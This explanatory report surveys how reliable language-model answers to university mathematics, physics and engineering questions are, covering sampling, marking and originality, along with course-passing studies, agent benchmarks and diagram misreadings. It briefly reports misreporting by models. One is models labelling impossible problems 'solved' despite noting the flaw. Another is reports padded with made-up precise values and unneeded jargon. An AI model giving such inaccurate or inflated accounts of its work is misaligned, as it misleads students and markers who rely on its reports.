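# How reliable are language-model answers to university technical questions? Correctness, completeness and originality in the classroom

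## What makes a technical answer correct, complete and original?

A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in response to a request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. University students give them problems in mathematics, physics, engineering and programming, sometimes to check their own work and sometimes instead of doing it. Teachers use them to draft solutions and mark students' work. How good an answer is depends on the standard used to judge it. An answer can be correct but leave out something the question asked for, or be correct and complete but not the work of the person who hands it in.

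A short exercise adapted from Steven Strogatz's textbook *Nonlinear Dynamics and Chaos* shows the difference. The task is to find all equilibria of the differential equation x′ = x − x³ and state their stability, where x′ is the rate at which x changes over time. An equilibrium is a value of x at which that rate is zero, so x stays there. *Introduction to Dynamical Systems*, a set of university lecture notes, calls an equilibrium stable if small disturbances die away or at least stay bounded, and unstable if they grow.

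The right-hand side factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Disturbances grow where its derivative, 1 − 3x², is positive and shrink where it is negative. The derivative is 1 at x = 0 and −2 at x = ±1, so the full answer is that 0 is unstable and both −1 and 1 are stable.

### How a model writes an answer, and why a second attempt can differ

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model produces them. The model takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by giving a token with score z a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software usually then draws one token at random according to these probabilities,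 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, four candidate tokens have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of T = 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.637, so more than a third of draws select a different token. Lowering T to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.869, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 0.453.

Many of the resulting differences affect only the wording, but some affect the answer. Suppose a model has written "the equilibria are x = 0 and x =", and both "1" and "±" are likely next tokens. After "±", the model will probably complete the answer with ±1. After "1", it may end the sentence and omit −1. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to catch such a slip, but they produce that reasoning by the same token-by-token procedure.

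Setting the temperature to zero usually means always taking the top-scoring token, which removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different text. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their scores can reverse their ranking, and everything after that point may differ. Horace He and colleagues explained this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog. They sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs.

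One independent attempt at a question is a run. A student normally sees one run.

### Correctness and completeness

An answer is correct if everything it says, including its steps and result, is true or works. It is complete if it includes every case, step and justification the question asked for. For example, suppose a question asks for all the equilibria of a system and whether each is stable. The answer "x = 0 is unstable and x = 1 is stable" is correct because both statements are true, but it is incomplete because it leaves out the stable equilibrium at x = −1. Adding "there are no others" would make the answer incorrect as well, because that statement is false.

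Completeness depends on the wording of the question. Giving the three equilibria and their stability fully answers the short version of the exercise, but Strogatz's textbook version also asks for a sketch of the flow along the line, graphs of x over time and an attempt at an exact solution.

Wrong steps can also produce a right result. Someone who miscalculates the derivative as 1 − 2x² gets 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = ±1, and so still reaches the right verdict on all three points. That answer is not correct under the definition above, though anyone who checks only the last line will think it is.

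Sometimes the question itself is flawed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 mechanics problems in two versions, one sound and one made physically impossible by a changed value or assumption. The correct response to the impossible version was to report that the problem had no solution. Three recent models failed to do so in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the text of the reply described the flaw and solved a repaired problem, but the status line at the end still read "solved". Software that reads only the status line would therefore miss a warning that an engineer reading the whole reply would see.

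### One answer, several marks

The incomplete equilibrium answer can get quite different marks. An autograder is software that marks an answer by comparing it with a key or by running code against tests. If the key lists all three equilibria and the autograder requires an exact match, the answer gets zero.

A mark scheme, or rubric, lists the points that earn marks. If it gives one mark for each equilibrium and one for each correct statement of stability, the same answer earns four marks out of six. Marks given for the sound parts of a wrong or unfinished answer are called partial credit.

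Without a marking scheme, a marker would probably look for the cause of the error. If the working includes the line "x² = 1, so x = 1", the cause is a dropped negative root, and one marker might deduct little for it. Another might deduct more, because every solution that starts below zero approaches −1 (unless it starts there), and the answer describes none of these solutions. Some studies report how closely their markers agreed because markers differ on such judgements.

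Real marking shows the same spread. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) marked models' solutions to university physics questions against a formal scheme in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*. On one electromagnetism question worth 11 marks, almost every model released up to January 2025 scored exactly 10. The models did the main calculation properly and failed only the last step, the direction of the induced current, so an all-or-nothing key would have given them zero. However, the scheme also gave zero for a correct final value that a model had forced out of flawed steps, so the derivative slip above would have lost many marks.

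When problems have several parts, the scoring rule can change the overall score. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of test problems drawn from research in theoretical physics, reports both the share of parts that are right and the share of problems with every part right. Five models gave 315 responses to one group of problems. Of these, 182 were completely right, 130 were partly right and three had nothing right. Counting only completely right responses gives a score of 58% and treats the 130 partly right responses the same as the three with nothing right.

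### Kinds of task and how people mark them

A closed question has one checkable answer, such as a number, a choice or a program that must pass tests. An open-ended task, such as a design project or a report, has many acceptable answers, and marking it requires judgement. Proofs lie between the two because a fixed statement can be proved in different ways.

| Kind of task | The equilibrium problem in that form | Usual marking | What the mark can miss |
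| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | Which of −1, 0 and 1 is unstable? | Autograder with a key | A lucky guess |
| Calculation | Find all equilibria and their stability | Autograder on the result, or a person with a mark scheme | Faulty steps, if only the result counts |
| Code | Write a function that returns the equilibria for any cubic | Autograder with tests | Failures on inputs outside the tests |
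| Proof | Prove that every solution starting above 0 tends to 1 | A person reading the argument | A gap the reader overlooks |
| Project | Model a real system with two stable states and defend the model | A person with a mark scheme | Faults outside the scheme |

A single study may mix several of these methods. Chen, Eggl and colleagues, in *WIP*, gave six models 24 assignments from three engineering courses. An autograder marked the multiple-choice and programming answers. Two graduate students marked the algorithm designs with a rubric and settled their disagreements together. For short conceptual answers, the researchers used blind marking, in which the marker does not know whether a student or a model wrote the answer. They mixed the models' answers with the students' and gave them all to the course's teaching assistant.

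Two accuracy percentages may not be comparable if the answers were marked differently. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) scored OpenAI's o4-mini on the final answer alone, while Donaldson and colleagues also marked the steps. Both report accuracy in physics, but o4-mini could get its marks despite bad reasoning, as long as the final answer was correct.

Passing a mark scheme also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct and complete. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested models on open-ended accounting work, with about ten checks for each document. They warn that a document can pass every check and still have errors or omissions elsewhere. The same must be true of a marked design report, since nobody checks every line.

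Answer keys can also be wrong, so a model marked wrong on a hard question may have answered correctly. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 research-level mathematics questions, each with a single well-defined answer that was not a proof. They used language models to check each response against the key. During the later rounds of testing, the question writers still had to correct four keys, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Stump and colleagues also cite a review that found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a well-known collection of hard mathematics problems.

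### Four meanings of originality

People who call an answer original may mean that nobody copied it from a source, that it differs from other answers, that it solves an unfamiliar problem, or that it is the student's own work. An answer can be original in one of these senses but not another, as in the equilibrium problem.

For a closed question, a match with a source or a classmate's answer is weak evidence of copying, because every complete and correct answer lists the same three numbers with the same three labels. Only the wording and the method can vary, such as using a graph instead of a derivative. Close similarity would be much stronger evidence in a design project, where there are many good answers.

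The problem also appears in the textbook, and a web page called *Fixed Points & Stability* (2021) works through it. A model that gets it right may have derived the answer or reproduced a solution from its training text, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which. Testing whether a model can derive an answer requires problems without a published solution.

Whether an answer is the student's own work depends on how it was produced. The answer "−1 stable, 0 unstable, 1 stable" reads the same whether a student derived it, copied it from a friend or pasted it from a chatbot, so a marker can't tell which from the text alone. Longer answers give more clues through their style, but Donaldson and colleagues note that there is no consistent method for detecting AI text. Drafts, a record of edits or a conversation with the student can provide evidence that the finished answer lacks.

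Contamination is the presence of a test question or its solution in a model's training text. It can inflate a score because the model may recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Stump and colleagues expect their own questions to become contaminated, so that later models score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability. The questions have been online, without the answers, since June 2026, and many rest on recent papers that will end up in future training text.

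Yang and Wang plan to put a canary string in every file they release. This is a distinctive piece of text that can reveal, if it appears in a model's output, that the model trained on the file. They also keep a private set of problems with new numbers.

Contamination weakens some conclusions more than others. A student who wants help with a standard textbook exercise benefits if it was in the model's training data, so a contaminated score may be quite an accurate measure of how well the model answers such exercises. It is a poor predictor of how the model would do on a new examination paper.

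### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering a given question correctly in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability that three runs are all correct is 0.9³ = 0.729. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the probability that at least one is correct is 0.999. In general, if each run has probability p of being correct, the probability that all k runs are correct is pᵏ, which researchers call pass^k. The probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which they call pass@k.

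The same multiplication applies across a problem sheet. If a model has a 0.95 chance of answering each of ten independent questions correctly, its expected mark is 95%, but its chance of getting the whole sheet right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of sheets contain at least one error, and nothing shows the student where the errors are.

Researchers estimate these quantities by counting groups of runs. If nine of ten runs are correct, 84 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only correct answers, so the all-correct estimate is 0.70. Every group contains at least one correct answer, so the at-least-one estimate is 1, although three new runs could still all fail. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the at-least-one formula, and *Bank-World* (2026) gives the all-correct one. *Bank-World* adds that the result can be read as the chance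 of success in new runs only if the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), which traces the at-least-one score to the paper on the code-writing model Codex, also lists independence among its assumptions.

Questions also differ in difficulty, so the mean score does not determine the other two. Here are two imaginary sets of ten questions:

| | Mean score | Expected share right in all three runs | Expected share right at least once in three |
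| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every question has a 0.9 chance | 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Nine questions always right, one always wrong | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Actual results fall between these patterns. Stump and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, 20 times on each of their 100 questions. It was right in 52% of runs. It solved 27 questions every time, 48 only some of the time and 25 never. If it had had the same 52% chance on every question, it would have solved practically all of them at least once and practically none every time.

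Yang and Wang tested two OpenAI models on 25 hard mechanics problems, with three runs each. GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of the problems at least once but only 16 every time, while GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run.

The mean score is the relevant one for a student who asks once and copies the answer. The best-of-several score is useful mainly to someone who can recognise a right answer among wrong ones, as a programmer with good tests often can. The all-correct score suits work that nobody will check each time, and it can be far below the mean. In the accounting study by Huang and colleagues, the best model passed 69% of tasks in a single attempt and 44% in all eight attempts.

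If three runs of a model agree, that rules out some random slips, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, because a model can repeat an error as consistently as a correct answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, therefore counts separately the cases in which every run returns the same wrong verdict. Three runs that all give 0 and 1 but omit −1 agree on an incomplete answer.

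## Can a model pass a university course without the student's help?

A student passes a course by earning enough marks across homework, exams and often projects, so a model could pass while getting many answers wrong. To find out whether a model would pass, researchers have to give it the course's actual work and mark the results as they would a student's.

### 5,579 questions from EPFL

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) was an early large-scale attempt to find out. The researchers collected 5,579 questions from the exams, assignments and exercise sheets of 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. About 62% were multiple choice and the rest were open questions. They put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, using eight different prompts. The simplest just asked for the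 answer. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning first, showed worked examples, or told the model to criticise and revise its answer.

The two headline results for GPT-4 are 65.8% and 85.1%, and neither is the score of a student who simply asks once:

| What the figure counts | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- |
| One answer to the plain prompt | 55.9% |
| One answer to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 65.1% |
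| The most common result among the eight prompts | 65.8% |
| The best result among the eight prompts | 85.1% |

A student could use the majority method on multiple-choice questions by asking the model eight times and choosing the most frequent option. On open questions, Borges and colleagues took the most common grade among the eight answers, so a student would need someone to grade the answers first.

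The 85.1% counts a question as correct if at least one of GPT-4's eight answers was right, and multiple choice especially inflates this kind of score. On a question with four options, eight independent random guesses would include the right one about 90% of the time. GPT-4 was not guessing at random, but the student would still have to pick the right answer out of the eight.

GPT-4 also marked the open answers, on a four-level scale from correct to incorrect. To check its marks, 28 teaching staff marked answers to 933 questions without knowing which model or prompt had produced each answer. GPT-4's marks were only about 2.75 points higher than the staff's on average, but the gap reached 26 points for one course. The average over all courses is therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single course.

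With the majority method, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses and on the open questions in 77%. Raising the pass mark to 70% reduced the multiple-choice figure to 38%. These are not quite course passes, because Borges and colleagues left out labs, projects and any question that relied on a diagram or graph, and didn't weight exams and assignments as the courses did. Both models tested are long out of date, so the percentages now mainly show what students could get from ChatGPT in its first year.

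### One whole course: aerospace control

Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, included projects when they tested ChatGPT on AE 353, a compulsory third-year course on aerospace control systems at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. A control system measures what a machine is doing and corrects it, as an autopilot does when it keeps an aircraft level. In autumn 2024 the researchers gave the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, about 115 pieces of coursework, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, a final exam and three projects that each required Python code and a written report. ChatGPT did the homework at the same time as the class, according to Levey Larson (2025) in the university article *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost*.

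The researchers prompted ChatGPT by uploading a screenshot of the question, typing it in simplified notation, or supplying the relevant lecture notes before asking it. They also compared single attempts with repeated ones. On homework, ChatGPT could try again after the course software marked an answer wrong. On exams, the researchers asked follow-up questions to make it check its mathematics, and on projects they asked for one section at a time. They changed only the formatting of its answers. They ran each question three times and got nearly the same scores despite differences in wording.

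With the lecture notes and repeated attempts, ChatGPT finished with a B, as did the average student:

| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% | −1.06 |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% | +4.91 |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% | −16.65 |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% | −2.75 |

Weights of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects reproduce both totals exactly, so the course probably used these weights. The overall result depends heavily on how much the projects count. Without them, ChatGPT would have scored 89.9% and the class 86.7%. If the projects had counted for 60%, with homework and exams sharing the rest in the same proportion, ChatGPT would have scored about 75% and the class 83%.

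The prompting also mattered, though less. Puthumanaillam and colleagues set out to imitate a student who makes minimal effort, but the 82.24% score required someone to find the right lecture notes and pass on feedback. Single attempts at the typed-out questions scored about three to five points lower in most categories. A student who submitted those answers would have finished with roughly 79% under the same grade weighting.

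ChatGPT's exam average measures how well it handled familiar kinds of question, which is also what the exam tested in students. The automatically marked part of the final reused homework problems with new variants, and the written part consisted mostly of midterm problems with small changes. ChatGPT scored 97.4% on the automatic part and 86.5% on the written part. Students had received the midterm solutions before the final, but giving ChatGPT the same solutions made almost no difference.

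### What was wrong with the projects

ChatGPT scored 58.5% on the project code and 65.8% on the reports. The combined mark of 64.34% fits a weighting of 20% for code and 80% for reports, so most of the marks it lost were on the reports.

The code usually did the basic job but lost marks because its parts didn't fit together well, it handled errors badly, and it ran inefficiently. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that the model tended to use direct, brute-force methods where a good student would have used the principles of control to find a simpler one. They also found that its solutions took too little account of robustness, a controller's ability to keep working when conditions change. For example, a controller might hold a simulated aircraft steady in the standard test but lose control of it in a gust of wind.

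The reports described methods and presented results fairly well, but were weaker at analysing the results critically and justifying the design. Many followed the same pattern of observation, technical analysis and future recommendations, regardless of the project's instructions. They covered the required topics, so a marker who only checked for those topics could have given them a high mark.

Two faults made the reports look more expert than they were. One was jargon, including advanced concepts that a basic undergraduate analysis didn't need. Levey Larson gives the example of "quasi periodic oscillations", a term that appeared nowhere in the lectures or course materials, although ChatGPT had been given them all. The other was unjustified precision; a report might state that an aircraft settles in 3.472 seconds when nothing in the work supports the last three digits. The researchers highlight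 some of ChatGPT's precise values as hallucinated, or made up.

Such a number is worse than a vague one because readers will assume that someone measured or calculated it. It also hides the fact that the answer is incomplete, because it appears in the report where the derivation or simulation result should be.

The projects are the least certain part of the comparison because there were only three, all in one course. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't say who marked the reports or whether the markers knew that ChatGPT had written them. A marker who knew might have been harsher on the jargon. Still, a gap of almost 17 points is large, and a marker could check the work itself for the faults the paper describes.

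### Newer models on shorter assignments

The 2026 follow-up from Illinois, by Chen and colleagues, used better models and got much higher scores. Overall scores on its 24 assignments ranged from 93.08% for GPT-4o to 98.47% for GPT-5-Thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-Instant and Claude Sonnet 4 scored in between.

| Type of assignment | Number | Scores of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
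| Multiple choice | 4 | 87.5% for GPT-4o, 100% for the rest |
| Programming | 4 | 100% for all |
| Algorithm design | 4 | Above 96% for all |
| Short conceptual answers | 12 | 86.94% to 96.67% |

Every model did worse on the short conceptual answers than on the long algorithm designs. The errors included faulty mathematical reasoning, incomplete or inconsistent explanations, and methods that the course hadn't taught. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also misread some equations and numbers in screenshots, so they lost marks on problems they could otherwise have solved.

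Four programming questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model with a 0.8 chance of getting each one right would get all four right 41% of the time. All 12 conceptual questions came from one numerical methods course, so the scores on them may reflect that course as much as the type of question.

The marking also differed between question types. Only the conceptual answers were marked blind, and they scored lowest. Those questions may have been harder for the models, or the marking may have been stricter; the study can't separate the two.

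Chen and colleagues didn't include any projects, so these results don't overturn the project result from AE 353. Their assignments resemble AE 353's homework and exams, where ChatGPT was already scoring around 90%. The newer scores are good evidence that models had become very strong on that kind of work by 2025, but they don't show how well the same models would design a controller, get the code working and defend their choices in a report.

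### Agents on long programming projects

In the AE 353 study, ChatGPT wrote code that a person then had to run. An agent is a program that lets a model run commands, edit files, look at the results and try again, for hours if necessary. This approach suits project work much better, and researchers tested it on student projects in 2026.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 20 projects from an online judge, a website that compiles and tests programs undergraduates write for their coursework. GPT-5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored highest, with 77.85 out of 100. Tests counted for 80% of the score, and a language model's review of whether the code followed the rules counted for 20%. Across all the agents, only 27.38% of submissions were fully accepted. That figure includes repeated attempts at the same project and submissions from much weaker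 models, so it is consistent with the higher top score.

Some failures were omissions. In a train-ticket project, all the agents built the user accounts and the train search but left out the system for managing seats. Other failures were errors in details or in efficiency. In a bookstore project, agents matched parts of words, so a search for "math" also returned "mathematics". In a project to manage a programming contest, the agents' code re-sorted every team after each change, although only a few positions could have moved, and ran out of time. ChatGPT's control code also tended to use brute force.

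*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used longer projects. Its 112 tasks include 57 university programming labs whose instructions allowed students at least two and a half months. The rest come from open-source software and research code, and the overall scores combine all three kinds. Each task has many parts, each with its own tests, and later parts may depend on earlier ones. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completely solved 25.00% of the tasks and passed 53.05% of the tests when an outer program sent it back to unfinished work. When the agent could stop on its own, it completely solved 16.96% of the tasks.

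The agents' plans missed many of the links between parts of the project, and their later changes sometimes broke parts that had worked. They also wrote few tests of their own, and more tests would have helped them notice when something broke. These problems come from losing track of a long project, which a set of short assignments can't reveal.

Li and colleagues ran several generations of OpenAI models in the same agent, which gives some idea of how fast results were improving:

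| Model | Year of release | Tasks completely solved | Tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 3.57% | 28.30% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 8.04% | 36.86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 13.39% | 43.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 21.43% | 50.84% |

A course would normally give partial credit, so the share of tests passed is closer to a course mark than the share of tasks solved. Li and colleagues don't give students' scores on the same tests, so we can't tell how far below students these agents scored. The labs are also public, and the agents' scores may be higher because the models saw them in training.

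Newer models have since replaced all of these models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This barely affects the conclusion that a model can pass closed homework and exam questions, because later models have generally done better on them. It affects the conclusion about projects much more, because the evidence on reports comes from the free ChatGPT of 2024 and the evidence on long programming projects stops at models from spring 2026. A student using a current agent should expect more than 64% on projects like those in AE 353, but none of these studies shows how much more.

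### What teachers found in their own courses

Several teachers report that agents do much better than the long-project tests would suggest. Kästner (2026), in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework assignments*, reports that agents could do every assignment in an upper-level course on building software around machine-learning models. *A DIY DPDK Software Router for Networking Education* (2026) describes a networking course where students build a software router, and reports that models solve all the exercises "with consistently high grades". Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, says that models can complete most of the assignments in an introductory AI course.

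A committee at MIT (2026) took a similar view of the whole university, saying that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments in its classes. Higher Ed Dive, a news site, quotes the committee as saying that AI can give credible solutions and reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum". But a credible solution may still be wrong, and the committee was giving its judgement rather than the results of a marked test.

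These accounts and the agent tests can both be right. Li and colleagues chose long projects and counted one as solved only if every test passed. A teacher's assignment is often shorter, and the mark scheme may not require every feature. Teachers also see newer models than those tested in the published studies. However, their accounts don't include marks for individual pieces of work, so nobody can check how high the grades were or how many attempts the models needed.

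Kästner's account is the most useful on writing, which the agent tests leave out. Kästner used to ask students for written reflections, for example on what had been challenging in a project, but concluded that a model could answer any such question well if students could see the marking criteria. Reports in that course now serve only as a guide to the code, and each student answers questions in a 15-minute meeting with a teaching assistant. Quite a few fail the first time. Kästner's conclusion suggests that the weakness models showed in reports in 2024 may no longer protect a course, but it is based on one teacher's experience, and AE 353 asked for more technical reports.

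Agents may make even copying and pasting unnecessary. 404 Media's *What's the point of school when AI can do your homework* describes an agent named Einstein, whose maker advertised in February 2026 that it would log into Canvas, a widely used coursework website, and do a student's classwork. Einstein went offline that month after a trademark complaint. In The Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, said that Einstein might never have been real, but that such an agent would exist within six months if it didn't already. There is no independent test of whether Einstein could pass an assignment or a course.

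A supervised exam makes it harder to pass a course on a model's work alone. In the networking course, the router project earns only bonus credit, which counts only if the student passes a closed-book exam without the bonus. In AE 353, where coursework counts in full, ChatGPT's homework and projects would earn 37.4 of the 50 marks available for them, using the weights above. The student would need to score about 65% in supervised exams to finish on 70%, or about 45% to finish on 60%.

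## How often are calculations and derivations correct?

By late 2025, the best models were earning about 96% to 100% of the marks on written undergraduate physics problems, but they were less reliable when they had to read a figure. On a set of doctoral entrance exams in engineering, the best model picked the right option only about 80% of the time.

The physics scores come from University College London (UCL), where Donaldson and colleagues had people mark the models' working as well as their final answers.

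### Three sets of physics questions

The first UCL set has 30 questions, ten each on classical mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics. Each subject has eight calculations and two questions to answer in words, like an ordinary undergraduate exam. Six models answered this set between November 2024 and February 2025. In November and December 2025, four newer models answered a second set, made up of 18 of the same questions. A third set has 15 new questions that all depend on a diagram.

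Each model answered every question three times, each in a new chat, through the website a student would use. The prompt included the number of marks available and instructions to act as a top physics student and work step by step.

The markers gave full credit for any valid method with enough reasoning, and none for a right result from flawed steps. One mechanics question shows why the second rule matters. A moving particle decays into two photons, one going forwards and one backwards, and the student has to convert their energies from the particle's frame of reference to the laboratory's. Early models consistently used the standard Lorentz transformation, which converts in the opposite direction. With the numbers in the question, each photon has 5 GeV (a unit of energy) in the particle's frame. In the laboratory, the forward photon has 15 GeV and the backward one about 1.7 GeV. The wrong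 transformation swaps these energies, so an autograder that only checked for the two numbers could accept the answer.

The first set was marked a little less thoroughly than the others. A marker read the first of the three answers in full and scanned the other two for the main steps and results, then marked all three in full if anything looked wrong. Any slips the scan missed would have raised the early models' scores.

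### How much the scores improved

On the 30-question set, GPT-4o scored 55.68% in electromagnetism, and the best early-2025 model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, scored 90.53%. Both models did better in each of the other two subjects, where GPT-4o scored about 85% and o3-mini-high about 99%.

ChatGPT-5.1 later scored 97.96% in electromagnetism, 98.74% in mechanics and 100% in quantum mechanics. These results are for the 18-question set, which leaves out four of the electromagnetism questions, including a circuit problem that most early models got almost entirely wrong. Donaldson and colleagues therefore recalculated the early models' scores on the same 18 questions:

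| Model | Tested | Mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Late 2024 | 83.02% | 87.01% | 58.50% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 91.19% | 96.05% | 80.27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Early 2025 | 96.23% | 98.31% | 96.60% |
| o3-mini-high | Early 2025 | 98.74% | 98.31% | 91.84% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | 98.74% | 100% | 97.96% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Late 2025 | 99.37% | 98.31% | 96.60% |
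| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Late 2025 | 100% | 97.74% | 96.60% |

On this comparison, most of the improvement had already happened by February 2025. DeepSeek-V3's electromagnetism score rises from 89.02% to 96.60% just because the set changed, and on the new set ChatGPT-5.1 beats it by only two marks out of 147. In mechanics, o3-mini-high and ChatGPT-5.1 have the same score.

The set had also become too easy to separate the models. ChatGPT-5.1 lost only five of 483 marks across the three subjects, so a new model could barely improve on it. Some of the marks that models still lost in electromagnetism were for incomplete answers, which left out a final step or a fact.

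### Misreading a circuit

Six of the original 30 questions came with a figure, but five of them could be solved from the text alone. The sixth asked for the current through an ammeter and the energy that a 12-volt battery delivers in four seconds, and only the circuit diagram showed how the parts connected. The models from 2024 scored between 12.1% and 15.2% on it because they put resistors on the wrong branches or invented junctions.

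A made-up circuit shows how one such mistake makes the rest of the answer wrong. Suppose current from a 12 V battery passes through a 2 Ω resistor and then splits between a 6 Ω resistor and a 3 Ω resistor, with the ammeter on the 3 Ω branch. The two parallel resistors are equivalent to 2 Ω, so the total resistance is 4 Ω and the battery supplies 3 A. Two-thirds of that current flows through the 3 Ω branch, so the ammeter reads 2 A. In four seconds the battery delivers 12 × 3 × 4 = 144 joules.

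Suppose a model puts the 2 Ω resistor on the same branch as the 6 Ω one. The 3 Ω resistor then has the full 12 V across it and carries 4 A, while the other branch carries 12/8 = 1.5 A. The energy comes to 12 × 5.5 × 4 = 264 joules. Both answers are wrong, but a student who checks the equations and algebra will find no mistake, because they are correct for a different circuit. To catch the error, the student has to compare the model's description of the circuit with the diagram.

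It is unclear whether the early models were given the diagrams. Donaldson and colleagues call the early test text-only in one place, but elsewhere describe o3-mini-high as reasoning from the diagram provided. If a model had only the text, it was guessing at the layout, which is a different failure from misreading a diagram.

The third set avoids this problem because the models received the diagrams directly. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks on this set's version of the circuit question. ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied Kirchhoff's laws (the rules for adding up currents and voltages) properly but got small parts of the layout wrong.

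On the 15 diagram questions, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% in mechanics and electromagnetism and 96.30% in quantum mechanics. ChatGPT-5.1 scored between 93.69% and 95.83% in the three subjects, and GPT-4o scored between 80.83% and 87.39%.

### A horizontal force on a slope

One mechanics question in the diagram set shows a force pushing a 25 kg box on a slope, with a coefficient of static friction of 0.2. The task is to find the smallest force that stops the box from sliding down and the largest that doesn't push it up. The figure shows the force as horizontal, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated it as parallel to the slope.

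The direction matters because a horizontal push does two things. Part of it, F cos θ, acts up the slope, where θ is the slope's angle. The rest, F sin θ, presses the box into the surface and increases the friction available. Balancing the forces for a box of weight mg and a friction coefficient μ gives these limits:

| | Smallest force | Largest force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal push (correct) | mg(sin θ − μ cos θ)/(cos θ + μ sin θ) | mg(sin θ + μ cos θ)/(cos θ − μ sin θ) |
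| Push parallel to the slope | mg(sin θ − μ cos θ) | mg(sin θ + μ cos θ) |

For the 40° slope marked in the figure, the correct range is about 134 to 306 newtons. Treating the force as parallel to the slope gives 120 to 195 newtons. This second range looks plausible, and a student who had also misread the arrow would get the same numbers.

The error appeared in some runs but not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's three scores on this question had a standard error of 33.3 percentage points, which is possible with three runs only if at least one got full marks and at least one got zero. GPT-4o's scores varied almost as much. In this case, asking again could have exposed the mistake, but the student would still have had to look at the figure to decide which answer was right.

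### What caused the errors

Donaldson and colleagues suggest that a model uses the most common textbook version of a problem when it can't make out the details. This would explain both mistakes, because textbook forces on slopes are often parallel to the slope, and the standard Lorentz transformation appears far more often than its inverse. They also suggest that quantum mechanics suits models because it consists largely of manipulating symbols, and that newer models turn a picture into a written description before they calculate.

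These explanations are plausible but speculative. The researchers marked the models' answers but didn't examine the training text or the models' internal workings. They also didn't repeat the slope question with the word "horizontal" added to its text, which would have shown whether the figure was the whole problem.

There is better evidence for circuits. GPT-4o could not reliably list the parts of a circuit diagram or explain how they connected, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis* (2025). Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*, then tested the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on 83 problems from an undergraduate course at Georgia Tech. Judged on final answers, it solved 66 of them, or 79.52%. They sorted the 17 failures by cause:

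| Cause | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Voltage or current source read the wrong way round | 6 |
| Wrong direction for a current labelled in the diagram | 5 |
| Parts connected wrongly | 2 |
| Mistake in the analysis itself | 5 |

In 13 of the 17 failures, the model got a direction or a connection wrong. One failure had two causes, so the counts by cause add up to 18.

When Chen, Sun and colleagues cropped the picture to a single source, Gemini read the source's direction consistently. This is good evidence that clutter in the diagram caused many of the reading errors. They also built a system that used these crops to correct the model's first reading, compared the model's answer with the output of a circuit simulator, and tried again if the two disagreed. The system could refer any persistent disagreement to a person. It solved 81 of the 83 problems.

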